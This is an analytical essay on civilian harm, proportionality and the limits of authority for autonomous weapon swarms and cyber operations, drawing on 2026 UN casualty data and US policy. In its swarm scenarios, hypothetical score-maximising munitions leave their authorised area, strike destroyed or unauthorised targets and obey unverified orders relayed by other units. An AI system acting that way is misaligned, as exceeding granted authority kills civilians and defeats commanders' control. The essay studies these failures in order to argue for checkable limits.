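The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine publishes monthly minimum counts of the casualties it has verified. Its staff visit strike sites and speak to victims and witnesses. The mission's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) records at least 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured in October 2026, 95% more than in October 2025. 14ymedio's *Las víctimas civiles de la guerra en Ucrania aumentaron un 95%* (2026) breaks down the October figures by weapon, and the UN human rights office (OHCHR)'s *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) breaks down the June figures the same way.

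| Weapon | Killed / injured, June 2026 | Share of casualties | Killed / injured, October 2026 | Share of casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 126 / 907 | 45% | 177 / 1,108 | 55% |
| Short-range drones | 89 / 588 | 30% | 68 / 380 | 19% |
| Aerial bombs (October: glide bombs) | 44 / 280 | 14% | 92 / 331 | 18% |
| All causes, including those not listed | 293 / 1,990 | 100% | 372 / 1,981 | 100% |

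In the first ten months of 2026, the mission verified 2,957 deaths and 17,218 injuries, 63% more casualties than in the same months of 2025. The counts are least complete where the mission lacks access. For October, it verified 12 deaths in Russian-occupied territory. Blick reports that Russian authorities announced at least 90 there and 59 in Russia itself, which the mission could not verify.

The mission sorts casualties by type of weapon, not by who selected the target or when, so none of these figures measures harm from autonomous weapons. A long-range drone that flies to coordinates a person entered before launch does not select its own target. Operators steer many short-range drones using a live camera. Global Issues' *Short-range drones* (2025) reports that these cameras should in theory let operators distinguish civilians from military targets, but that the UN's findings suggested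 otherwise.

Some operators may be using the cameras to find civilians. Pitsuriak and Kovalenko (2026) report in the Ukrainian outlet Babel that a UN commission of inquiry described Russian videos and texts indicating deliberate drone attacks on civilians. Fresh information about where civilians are protects them only if the attacker is trying to avoid hitting them.

The casualty counts also don't account for the number of weapons used. In June, the mission attributed the rise in casualties so far that year largely to greater use of long-range weapons, so the increase does not show that each weapon had become more dangerous to civilians. To compare autonomous weapons with others, investigators would need to know, for each strike, how the attacker selected the target, how old the information was, and how many civilians were within the weapon's reach.

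## Proportionality when many weapons act together

An attacker with an up-to-date count of the people near a target must still judge whether the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, which would make the attack unlawful. A swarm or a salvo complicates this judgement because the answer can depend on whether the attacker considers one weapon, all the weapons sent at one target, or the whole operation.

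### Two forecasts with no common unit

Gillard (2018) argues in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* that incidental harm counts even if it reaches people through several steps. If bombing a power station stops a water purification plant and people fall ill, their illness counts, provided the attacker could reasonably have foreseen it. The ICRC sets no limit of time or distance on foreseeable harm.

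The attacker then weighs each kind of harm, based partly on how likely and how severe it is. In Gillard's view, destroying homes should weigh more than destroying business premises, because it drives people out of the area. Damage to a waterworks should weigh more if earlier attacks have damaged others.

The rule is stricter about what counts as advantage, which must be military and flow directly from the attack. An attacker therefore cannot count political gains or lower morale among the enemy's civilians. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a 2016 meeting of about twenty military, government and academic experts. Some thought that the weight of an advantage depends on both its size and its likelihood. A 50% chance that an enemy commander is in a building makes the building a more valuable target, but less valuable than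 if his presence were confirmed. One suggestion was that a huge gain with a tiny chance of success should not count at all.

Even with good forecasts, the attacker must compare a destroyed launcher with dead civilians, and no unit measures both. When an attack is meant to stop the enemy from killing civilians, both sides of the comparison include lives. One of Gisel's experts pointed out that the attacker must still decide how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent others.

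### What counts as excessive

Gillard finds no indication that harm must greatly outweigh advantage to be "excessive". The Statute of the International Criminal Court requires harm to be "clearly excessive" before an attack is a war crime, but that higher threshold does not change the rule for armed forces.

The usual test comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić at the ICTY. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Later versions refer to a reasonable military commander. The test leaves room for commanders to differ, and the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol allows "a fairly broad margin of judgment" but says the interests of civilians should prevail when there is reason to hesitate.

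Military manuals mostly give easy examples. A Belgian manual treats bombing an isolated fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city as excessive, while a Canadian one accepts an air strike on an ammunition dump with a farmer ploughing beside it. Harder cases produce less agreement. In 2010 the German federal prosecutor considered a NATO air strike in Afghanistan on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. He concluded that even several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been disproportionate, because the strike would deny the Taliban the fuel and kill a senior commander. This was a side remark in a decision not to prosecute, so it is weak authority.

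Gisel's experts also discussed a hypothetical strike on the leader of the Islamic State group and two junior commanders that would kill about 15 civilians and damage a school. One expert felt there was no clear answer on whether the strike would be proportionate. Others had seen different armed forces give radically different answers to the same scenario. The reasonable-commander test can therefore identify some plainly excessive attacks, but it doesn't give a single answer in less clear cases.

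### Collateral damage estimates and casualty cut-offs

Technologically advanced armed forces forecast civilian harm with a procedure called collateral damage estimation. Staff enter the munition, location and time of the strike, and account for whether the area is built up or crowded. Gisel's experts said that commanders understand the result as a statistical aid to one side of the proportionality comparison, the expected civilian harm. Gillard also stresses that these methods do not address whether the harm would be excessive.

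Many forces also set a casualty cut-off, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a more senior officer must approve the strike. According to the experts, these cut-offs usually don't apply to troops under enemy fire, and in recent conflicts they have fallen from double digits to single digits and sometimes to zero. Senior officers tend to have more information, more legal advice and more distance from the fighting. They may also feel less of the pressure to strike that builds when a team has spent weeks tracking a target.

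A cut-off is based on expected casualties alone and doesn't account for military advantage. If the cut-off is five, a strike on a supply lorry of little military value with four expected civilian deaths passes, although the harm may well be excessive. A strike with six expected deaths on a launcher that is about to fire at a city needs higher approval, even if it is clearly proportionate. Some cut-offs are stricter than the law for policy reasons. In Afghanistan in 2010, for example, the NATO-led force required commanders who approved strikes to determine that no civilians were present. Such policies can save lives, but the experts knew of cases where a coalition member without a cut-off had flown the mission instead.

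A salvo can also avoid higher approval if the planner records each weapon as a separate strike. If the cut-off is one expected death per strike, ten strikes with 0.3 expected deaths each need no higher approval, although together they are expected to kill three people. If the software rounds each estimate to the nearest whole number before adding them, the planner may see a total of zero.

### One weapon, one target or one operation

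Lawyers broadly agree that the unit for judging proportionality is neither a single strike nor a whole military campaign (*Reflections on "Incidental Harm"*, 2018). Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and several other states declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would assess the advantage of an attack "as a whole". Gisel's experts thought this phrase had to mean a finite operation. If attackers could count winning the war as the advantage, that would seem to outweigh any amount of civilian harm.

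Gillard's test is whether the advantage of one strike depends on the others. Destroying one anti-aircraft site may achieve little while neighbouring sites still cover the same airspace, so the planner should assess the strikes on all of them together. She also cites the Allied diversionary attacks around the Pas de Calais in 1944, which make military sense only in light of the landing in Normandy.

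The ICRC applies a similar test to autonomous weapons. If a user expects several strikes from one activation, the strikes count together only if they are related, for instance because they all serve to destroy an air-defence system. Sharing an operator, software or launch time is not enough. If thirty munitions searched for unconnected lorries across a province, each strike would therefore need its own justification.

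The ICRC judges the proportionality of each strike separately, but assesses its military advantage in light of the whole attack. Gillard groups the strikes and insists that the planner count harm and advantage across the same set of strikes. The difference can matter. Suppose bombers can pass safely only if a swarm destroys three radars, and the commander thinks a safe corridor would justify at most ten civilian deaths. Each strike is expected to kill six civilians. Since the corridor depends on every strike, a planner who assesses them separately might count the whole corridor as the advantage of each and find all three proportionate. Together, they would be expected to kill 18 civilians for one corridor, which exceeds the commander's limit. The ICRC's wording does not endorse counting the corridor three times, but Gillard's rule excludes it more clearly.

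A series of unrelated strikes raises the opposite concern, since each may be only slightly doubtful while the total harm is severe. In the Kupreškić case, ICTY judges suggested that the cumulative effect of such attacks could make them unlawful. Gillard finds little support for this, because it would turn a series of individually lawful attacks into a violation. She thinks repeated heavy harm may be a sign that the attacker is not taking the required precautions. One of Gisel's experts said that if strikes keep causing more harm than predicted, staff must revise their forecasts for the next ones.

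### Five weapons or ten

Even with a single target, the choice of unit of assessment affects the result. In a hypothetical salvo, each weapon has a 0.4 chance of destroying a rocket launcher and is expected to kill 0.3 civilians. If the weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of $n$ weapons destroys the launcher is $1-0.6^n$.

| Weapons fired | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian deaths | Percentage points added by the last weapon |
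|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.3 | 40 |
| 4 | 87% | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 95% | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 99% | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Judged one at a time, each of the ten weapons has a 40% chance of destroying the launcher and is expected to kill 0.3 civilians. The first five together have a 92% chance, with 1.5 expected deaths. The last five add only about 7 percentage points, with another 1.5 expected deaths. At that rate, about 21 civilians would die for each launcher destroyed, compared with 1.6 at the rate of the first five.

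Suppose the commander would accept up to four expected deaths for certain destruction of the launcher, and proportionally fewer when success is less likely. The law sets no such figure. Firing a single weapon would then justify up to 1.6 expected deaths and is expected to cause 0.3, so it passes. The ten-weapon salvo also passes, with three expected deaths against a limit of almost four. But a commander who assessed each additional weapon separately would stop after the fourth, because the fifth is expected to cause 0.3 deaths and its added advantage justifies only about 0.2.

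Proportionality may not require comparing a ten-weapon salvo with a smaller one, because the rule applies to an attack and the ten weapons are plausibly one attack. That comparison fits better under the duty to choose means and methods that minimise incidental harm. A ten-weapon salvo could therefore be proportionate and still unlawful if five weapons would feasibly have achieved the same aim.

The planner may be able to justify the last five weapons. If a surviving launcher would kill 50 civilians, raising the chance of destroying it by 7 percentage points saves about 3.6 lives on average, more than the 1.5 those weapons are expected to take.

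Air defences can also reverse the result. Suppose a battery can shoot down six weapons before it runs out of interceptors, and each weapon that gets through has a 0.7 chance of destroying the launcher. Five weapons would achieve nothing, but ten would have a 99% chance of destroying it because four would get through. If each weapon is judged separately, the six that are shot down offer no advantage, although the attack would fail without them. The reliability of a marginal comparison therefore depends on how well the planner has modelled the weapons' effects on one another.

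The harm may not rise in proportion to the number of weapons either. If one family lives beside the launcher, the first weapon may kill them all, and the others would add no deaths in that family. But the first explosion might also bring down a wall that had been shielding people next door, leaving them exposed to the later ones. Multiplying 0.3 by ten accounts for neither possibility, so staff would have to estimate the harm from the salvo as a whole.

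### When the launcher is already destroyed

In the original example, without air defences, the weapons might arrive one after another, and the third might destroy the launcher. The other seven could then add nothing to its destruction but would still be expected to kill 2.1 people. If hitting the wreck offers no further military advantage, the wreck is no longer a military objective, and continuing to attack it would violate the rule of distinction without any need to weigh the harm. Anyone who learns in time that this has happened must do everything feasible to call off the remaining weapons.

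If each weapon could detect whether the launcher was still intact and break off harmlessly if it was not, the salvo would use only about 2.5 weapons on average. The chance of destroying the launcher would still be 99%, but expected deaths would fall from 3 to about 0.75. This assumes that the weapons always classify the launcher correctly as intact or damaged, and that the unused ones have somewhere safe to go.

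Weapons that arrive within a second of one another leave no time for such a check. The waste is still foreseeable, because the planner can calculate before launch that, on average, about 7.5 of the ten will be unnecessary. The planner should consider spacing them out as an alternative method of attack, though this may not be feasible against strong defences, since weapons that arrive singly are easier to shoot down.

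### Whether a machine can make the judgement

Gillard writes that the proportionality decision "cannot result from the application of a mechanical formula" and calls it a value judgement for the commander. The advantage of destroying a launcher depends on what the enemy plans, what friendly forces are doing and what else has happened that day, and a weapon's sensors may detect none of this.

Supporters of automation can reply that commanders already use something close to a formula. Gisel's experts described matrices that rank harm and advantage as low, medium or high, and others that use numbers. High harm for low advantage immediately counts as excessive, while some other combinations go to a more senior officer. Human commanders disagree widely, so it would help to have a written rule that treats similar strikes alike and that lawyers can inspect before anyone uses it.

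But a rule that undervalues civilian lives would do so in every strike. Many of the experts valued the matrices as support for a commander, who can notice what a matrix leaves out, but did not want them to replace the commander. Software cannot simply learn the right answers from examples either, because experts disagree about the hard cases. The matrices are better grounds for letting software refuse plainly excessive attacks than for letting it approve the rest.

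Under a more modest proposal, software estimates the harm, and people decide in advance how much harm each kind of target would justify, as with Zając's "price tag" for enemy equipment. An accountable person then still makes the value judgement, and can do so calmly and with legal advice. This has some of the benefits that the experts saw in referring decisions to senior officers.

Those officers, however, consider a particular strike, while a preset limit on civilian deaths covers a whole class of targets. If Sari is right that attackers cannot fully weigh harm against advantage before they have an actual target, a limit set at activation is at most an instruction for a later assessment. The limit must also be defined per target or per weapon. If ten weapons are fired at one launcher, a limit of two deaths per weapon allows ten times as many deaths as a limit of two per launcher.

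Weights set in advance are hardest to rely on when the military advantage changes during the attack. A commander might decide at noon to accept two expected deaths per radar because bombers need a safe corridor at 12:40. If the bombers turn back at 12:20, the radars are probably still military objectives, but destroying them now offers a much smaller military advantage. Munitions that still apply the noon weight could then carry out strikes that no reasonable commander would approve.

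Defenders of advance weights can answer that people face the same limit. A crew cannot revise its judgement after firing a missile that has no communications link, and the legal test is what the crew could reasonably have expected when it fired. A commander could also attach conditions to a weight, such as cutting it to zero at 12:45 or on a signal that the bombers have turned back. These answers are good for short flights and foreseen changes, but weaker for a munition that searches for hours, because more can change in that time and a signal helps only if it gets through.

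A cautious commander could set the limit on civilian harm according to the lowest military advantage that seems likely at any point during the search. For a ten-minute search, that advantage might be only slightly below the advantage at launch. Over a whole day it could be close to zero, and the munition would then have to turn away from almost any target with civilians nearby.

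## The limits of the authority given to the system

A commander can limit an attack by capping expected civilian deaths. A complete permission also specifies who gave it, which targets it covers, where and for how long the weapons may strike, how many may strike, and what ends the permission.

Suppose a commander sends twelve loitering munitions against three rocket launchers that a reconnaissance drone has just filmed. The munitions have a link to an operator and exchange tasks with one another by radio. The table lists the terms of the permission and what a munition needs in order to check each one.

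| Limit | In this attack | What a munition needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | The commander, through the operator's station | An order it can trace to that station |
| Targets | The three launchers on the film | Evidence that an object is one of the three |
| Area | A box of 5 by 5 kilometres | Its own position and the object's |
| Time | 20 minutes from activation | A clock |
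| Quantity | At most four munitions per launcher | A count of strikes by the whole swarm |
| Effects | No strike within 150 metres of a farmhouse | A map and the object's position |
| End | Expiry, destruction of all three launchers, or a recall | A clock, damage reports and a working link |

A limit on the number of munitions used against each target is hard to check, whereas a time limit is the easiest. If jamming splits the swarm into two groups that cannot communicate, each group might send the permitted four munitions at the same launcher, so eight would strike it. The commander could prevent this by assigning four munitions to each launcher before take-off and forbidding any reassignment. But if the defenders then shot down all four, that launcher would survive even if there were spare munitions nearby.

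No commander can authorise an unlawful attack, so international humanitarian law sets the outer limit. Rules of engagement, a government or senior command's standing instructions on when its military may use force, often forbid things the law allows. The permission for a particular attack can be narrower still. For example, the rules of engagement might allow strikes on any enemy launcher in the region, while the commander has authorised strikes on only three. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, lists the law of war and the rules of engagement separately among the requirements for people who authorise or operate such weapons.

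A weapon may also be permitted to do much less than it can. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still decide whether the drone engages a target.

### The link fails at minute 12

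Twelve minutes after activation, the enemy jams the link to the operator. The munitions can still exchange short messages with each other, and their permission has eight minutes left.

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to call off or suspend an attack once it is clear that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Suppose the reconnaissance drone, which uses a different frequency, shows a full bus stopping beside one of the launchers at minute 13. The operator knows that the strike on that launcher should stop but cannot send the munitions an abort command. The munitions could still abort on their own, but their sensors may not recognise the bus.

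The operator has probably not breached the duty, because the law requires only what is feasible. The commander's decision to launch is harder to defend. Jamming is common in war, so the commander could foresee that the last chance for a person to stop the strikes might come at minute 12 rather than during each dive. If the attack was lawful only while somebody was watching for buses, the munitions needed a rule for what to do after they lost contact with the operator.

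The permission could last until somebody withdraws it, in which case the munitions carry on to minute 20 unless a recall gets through. Alternatively, the permission could lapse unless somebody renews it. If the operator's station sends a renewal every minute and a munition stops after missing two, the swarm stops at about minute 14, but the enemy can then defeat the attack with a jammer.

One compromise is to let a munition that loses its link finish only the strikes its operator had already approved. According to Just Security, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, worked roughly this way. Operators selected the targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U loitering munition can instead find, select and attack targets where radio control is impossible,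 so losing the link would not end its search for new targets.

The Department of Defense's directive requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. If the link is down, a munition about to exceed its limits cannot get that input, so it must stop. But the requirement does not make a munition stop for losing the link while it is still within its permitted area and 20-minute limit, so the commander has to state in the permission whether it may continue.

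A munition can also suspend its attack by circling until the link returns. The 20 minutes keep running while it circles, and if they run out first, the munition needs a safe place to come down.

### A launcher outside the box

At minute 14, one munition detects a launcher 400 metres north of the box. The munition is not authorised to strike it, whether it is one of the original three or a fourth. Any of the three could have left the box from any point inside it, since a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than 9 kilometres in 14 minutes.

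This holds even if the launcher is a lawful target. If the commander looked for civilians only inside the authorised area, nobody knows who is near this launcher. A strike outside that area could therefore also break the law on precautions.

An optimiser that maximises target value would cross the edge of the box to attack the launcher. If the launcher is worth 10 points and the munition has a 0.8 chance of destroying it, the strike adds an expected 8 points, while turning back adds none. The formula does not include the edge of the box, and even a 5-point penalty for crossing it would leave the strike ahead by 3.

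The munition might also cross the edge without detecting it. If the jamming blocks satellite navigation as well, the munition has to estimate its position from its own movements. At 180 kilometres an hour, it flies 24 kilometres between minutes 12 and 20, so if the estimate drifts by 1% of the distance flown, it could be off by 240 metres by the end. To stay inside the box reliably, the munition would have to keep 240 metres from every edge, which reduces the usable area from 25 square kilometres to about 20.

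Just Security describes a closely related case in which a brigade launches a swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, even inside the original search area, because the commander assessed the formation as a target and not each tank.

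The answer affects how the Department of Defense classifies the weapon. The department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. By this definition, a swarm authorized to strike only the three filmed launchers is semi-autonomous, and one authorized to strike any launcher in the box is autonomous. But if the munitions cannot distinguish the three launchers from a fourth of the same model, both swarms will attack the same objects.

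### A target that is already destroyed

At minute 15, the swarm's software proposes that a munition strike a launcher that another munition hit a minute earlier. If the launcher is destroyed, the permission to strike it has ended, even if part of the quota of four remains. However, smoke may hide the damage.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the launcher still works. A second munition with a 0.8 chance of destroying a working launcher then has only a 0.08 chance of achieving anything. The optimiser would still send it, because destroying a working launcher is worth 10 points, which gives the strike an expected score of 0.8, and an unused munition scores nothing. If each strike is expected to kill 0.3 civilians, strikes on launchers with the same one-in-ten chance of working would kill an average of 3.75 civilians for each working launcher destroyed, compared with about 0.4 for launchers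 known to be intact.

The limit "at most four munitions per launcher" is ambiguous, because a programmer might treat it as a quota that the swarm may use up or as a ceiling that applies only while the launcher still works. Whoever grants the permission therefore needs to specify how likely it must be that the launcher still works before another munition may attack, and what counts as evidence. If no authorised target remains, the munition has to abandon its attack. Otherwise, an optimiser might switch to a nearby fuel lorry, which could well be a military objective but is not an authorised target.

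### An order from a neighbour

At minute 16, a third munition receives a message from a neighbour that reassigns it to an object at certain coordinates. The neighbour cannot show where the order came from.

Swarms reassign tasks locally so that the nearest unit can take over when another is shot down, without waiting for a distant operator. If the neighbour's message only moves the munition from one of the three launchers to another, and the commander allowed such swaps, the munition may not need a new order. It can check the message against its own copy of the permission to confirm that the new launcher is on the list, inside the permitted area and within the quota. It must still identify the object when it arrives, because the neighbour may have sent the wrong coordinates.

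If the message adds a fourth launcher or extends the attack to minute 30, the munition needs proof that the order came from the commander, because a neighbouring drone can divide up an existing permission but cannot enlarge it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on the use of AI in national security, defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so a drone is not part of it.

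The operator's station could sign its orders with a cryptographic key, so that a munition could verify an order even after several other munitions had relayed it. Each order would also need a time and a serial number, or the enemy could record a genuine one and replay it later. If an order fails these checks, the munition should ignore any part of it that goes beyond the permission it already has.

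An optimiser with no other checks would accept a message giving it a new target if that target raised its score. In the bidding system by Mammadov and colleagues, for example, the records that units exchange have no field for who authorised a strike.

### One compromised unit

The neighbour at minute 16 may be faulty or under enemy control. In *RoboRebound*, Gandhi, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied how much damage a few such units can do in groups of civilian robots. They surveyed 34 protocols for coordinating robots in warehouses, transport, surveillance and other work, and found a version of the same weakness in all of them. Each robot reports things that the others often cannot check, and the group acts on the combined reports.

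In one simulation, 125 robots had to travel as a group past obstacles to a destination. Ten compromised robots posed as other robots and reported false positions between the real ones and the destination. The real robots kept away from those positions to avoid colliding with robots that were not there. Even robots that had had no contact with the ten went off course, because they reacted to the movements of neighbours that had.

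Gandhi and colleagues add two simple chips to each robot, at about €3 each. One sits between the sensors and the main computer and certifies the sensor readings, and the other sits between the computer and the motors and certifies the commands. An attacker who reprograms the main computer cannot change either chip without altering the hardware. Other robots regularly download the robot's log, rerun its program on the certified sensor data and compare the results with the certified commands. If they match, the auditing robot issues a token.

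Each robot must keep collecting tokens from different neighbours, one more than the maximum number of robots the designers assume an enemy could compromise. If that maximum is three, a robot needs four tokens, so at least one comes from an honest neighbour. A robot that cannot collect enough goes into a safe mode, for example by cutting power to its motors. Refusing an audit or driving out of radio range therefore does not help a compromised robot for long.

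Expiring tokens limit how long a compromised robot can misbehave, but do not prevent it from misbehaving. Gandhi and colleagues call this property "bounded-time interaction" and accept that in some uses the remaining time is enough to cause lasting damage. A flock of robots soon recovers once the compromised ones shut down, but a munition flying at 180 kilometres an hour with ten seconds left before its tokens expire can travel 500 metres and explode.

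The audits also test only whether a robot followed its program, not whether it had permission. If every munition runs an optimiser that ignores the edge of the box and one is about to strike outside it, its neighbours will rerun its log, find that it followed the program, and issue a token. Tokens from neighbours cannot replace a renewal from the operator, because they contain no information about whether the commander still wants the attack. The method would still help against the false order at minute 16 if the program includes the limits of the permission and the audits are frequent enough.

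### Group behaviour that nobody predicted

A swarm can also exceed its authority even when every unit works properly. Suppose each munition moves towards whichever launcher its neighbours report most confidently. One early report could draw all twelve to the same launcher before any had counted the others. Each munition would be attacking an authorised target inside the box and on time, but together they would far exceed the limit of four and the harm the commander expected.

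Because of such possibilities, the ICRC considers complex swarms based on machine learning likely to be indiscriminate by nature. It says that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain is like firing blind.

Supporters of swarms can reply that a commander need not predict every path if the limits hold. Perhaps nobody knows which munition will strike which launcher, or from what direction. But if the munitions can strike only those three launchers, inside the box, before minute 20 and with at most four munitions per launcher, the commander can judge every permitted outcome in advance. The ICRC proposes limits with the same purpose for weapons it would not ban.

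The reply is convincing for limits that a munition can check with a clock and a map. It is much weaker for limits on targets, because the machine learning that makes the swarm unpredictable may also be used to identify launchers. A munition that mistakes a bus for a launcher can stay within the box, the time limit and the quota and still kill the passengers. This risk is small if the box contains nothing that the munitions could mistake for a launcher. If the box contains a busy road, the commander also needs to know how often the recognition software fails when the units act together.

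Even simple limits can fail. If each munition has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving its assigned area, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one leaves is about 1.2% for a group of twelve and 63% for a swarm of a thousand. Jamming or a shared software fault could also send many out at once.

The Department of Defense's directive deals with unpredictability mainly through testing. Before use, weapons must undergo realistic tests against enemies who adapt, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". These tests can reveal some surprises and how often they occur, but they cannot show that no others remain. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not reducing risk as far as possible by never engaging.

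### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

Under the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most of these weapons before formal development begins, and again before American forces field them. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are supervised weapons that strike equipment to defend bases or crewed vehicles against saturation attacks. The directive does not cover mines or autonomous cyber capabilities.

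This approval covers a type of weapon and its intended use, not any particular attack. Just Security says the directive can naturally be read to mean that the US military does not currently authorise deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and says it knows of no reports to the contrary. That reading goes further than the text, which sets out how officials can approve such weapons and does not prohibit them.

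The 2023 text of the directive may no longer be in force. The White House memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, followed by annual reviews, to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, so the update was due by about 3 September. No news report has confirmed a new version.

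The memorandum contains two aims that could conflict in the update. The White House wants AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also wants to prevent adversaries from disabling any system that American forces depend on. If a swarm loses its link, stopping would better satisfy the first aim, while continuing would better satisfy the second.

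American targeting doctrine is also moving towards software that initiates actions itself. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which relays Bloomberg, reports that a doctrine revision approved in April 2026 describes humans as initiating actions today and envisages future systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the doctrine one day allowed a swarm to propose its own targets under human monitoring, the new target at minute 16 could be a legitimate proposal, but nobody could reject it because the operator lost contact at minute 12.

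## Cyber attacks: identifying the system that is about to be hit

IHL covers software that breaks into networks, although the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons does not. In July 2026 the ICRC told a United Nations forum that all military cyber operations in armed conflicts must comply with IHL, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*, a summary on a digital policy site. However, the duties to verify a target and weigh civilian harm apply mainly to "attacks", and states disagree about which cyber operations are attacks.

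### When a cyber operation is an attack

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence. Typing a command is not violent, so lawyers look at its consequences. The second edition of the Tallinn Manual (2017) counts a cyber operation as an attack if those who launch it can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Using code to make a generator shake itself apart is therefore an attack, while copying the generator's maintenance records is only espionage because it causes no such harm.

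Many cyber operations disable equipment without physically damaging it. Suppose code erases the control software of a power station that supplies an air-defence radar. The turbines are undamaged, but they cannot run until engineers restore the software. Most of the Tallinn experts would count a loss of function as damage if the repair requires new physical parts, and some would also count having to reinstall an operating system. The ICRC goes further and treats an operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack. France said in 2019 that an operation can be an attack if equipment stops providing its service, even temporarily. Israel said in 2020 that a loss of function does not make an operation an attack unless physical damage is also expected. France would therefore treat erasing the software as an attack, while Israel would do so only if the attacker expected physical harm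 to follow.

The broader view fits the purpose of the law, because a town loses its water whether the enemy bombs the pumps or disables their controllers. Supporters of the narrower view reply that armed forces have long jammed radios and radars without treating this as an attack, and that the broader view could require a proportionality assessment for a ten-minute interruption. Counting only disruptions above a minimum level of seriousness would answer that objection, but states have not agreed on that level.

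States and experts also disagree about whether data are an "object". Most of the Tallinn experts thought they are not, because nobody can see or touch them. On that view, an enemy could erase a country's pension records without attacking a civilian object, as long as the computers still worked. Norway treats data as objects, which gives civilians more protection. But almost every cyber operation alters some data, so even defacing a civilian website might then be an unlawful attack. A compromise would protect only data that civilians depend on, such as medical and bank records. CADE reports that the ICRC asked in its July statement for more discussion of non-physical damage and civilian data, so agreement does not seem close.

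Autonomous software makes the threshold for an attack harder to apply because it may choose the method. If an operator tells an agent to stop a radar for an hour, the agent might change a password, erase a disk or burn out the power supply. Israel would probably class only the last as an attack, while France might class all three that way. Unless the operator restricts the methods in advance, nobody knows when the agent is activated which rules will apply. The cautious course is to check the target, the civilians affected, the expected harm and the authority in every case. The duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies to military operations even below the threshold.

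### An address is not an identity

Attack software usually finds a machine through its IP address, the number that routers use to deliver data to it. The address doesn't show who owns the machine or what it does, and hundreds of organisations may share one. Internet providers also reassign addresses, so a target list that was correct last month needs checking again. At an invented rate of 1% a day, about 26% of the addresses on a list would have changed hands after 30 days.

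A network scan can identify a machine's make and the software it runs. Like a vehicle's engine heat, these are proxies for whether the target is military, since the same model of industrial controller may run a missile factory or a brewery. If an enemy routes an intrusion through a clinic's hijacked computer, a system that automatically strikes back at the apparent source would hit the clinic.

Better evidence is often available only from inside the machine, for instance from its files or the equipment attached to it, so the attacker has to break in before knowing whether the machine is a lawful target. Breaking in to look may be lawful espionage in an armed conflict, but it still needs authorisation and may alert the enemy.

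Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, shows how precisely malicious code can identify its target from inside a machine. The code checked for an arrangement of industrial equipment that matched Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and left the equipment alone if it did not find a match. It still infected tens of thousands of other computers, because it ran this check only before doing damage and could spread without it. Many people attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither has acknowledged it, and lawyers dispute whether IHL applied, since there was no open armed conflict.

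The check could establish that the code had reached the right equipment, but people had to decide whether damaging that equipment was lawful. The check also depended on the target having an unusual configuration, which an army's email server may not have.

### When military and civilian users share a machine

A network scan finds machines but doesn't show who depends on them, which the attacker has to find out to learn where civilians are. A railway's scheduling system may schedule trains for both troops and commuters. Its military use can make it a military objective even if most of the railway's passengers are civilians, but the attacker must then count the harm to those passengers.

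Cloud computing makes it harder to identify the system that an attack will hit. A data centre may run an army's logistics software and a pharmacy's prescription system on the same physical computer, and its operator may move either one to another computer at any time. If the army's software has moved since the attacker identified the computer, the attack could hit only the pharmacy's system. According to CADE, the ICRC wants states to improve the protection of civilian digital infrastructure, including data centres that military operations may put at risk.

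The Tallinn Manual applies a version of the ban on area bombardment to shared infrastructure. Suppose a building holds two military servers and 500 civilian ones, and the attacker could disable the military servers separately. Shutting down the cooling for the whole building would treat it as a single target, so the attack would be unlawful if it harmed the civilian servers.

Cyber operations can also do less harm than bombs. If an attacker can disable the two servers for a day without hurting anyone, bombing the data centre would be hard to justify. The duty to choose the means of attack that minimises civilian harm may then require the cyber operation, if it is feasible and likely to work. An autonomous system could offer that advantage only if it could reliably find the two servers and confine its effects to them.

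### Effects that spread

The reach of a bomb depends mainly on its size and where it lands. The reach of self-spreading code depends on connections that the attacker may not know about. Suppose each infected machine infects an average of $R$ others. If $R$ is below 1, one escaped copy will infect on average

$$N=\frac{1}{1-R}$$

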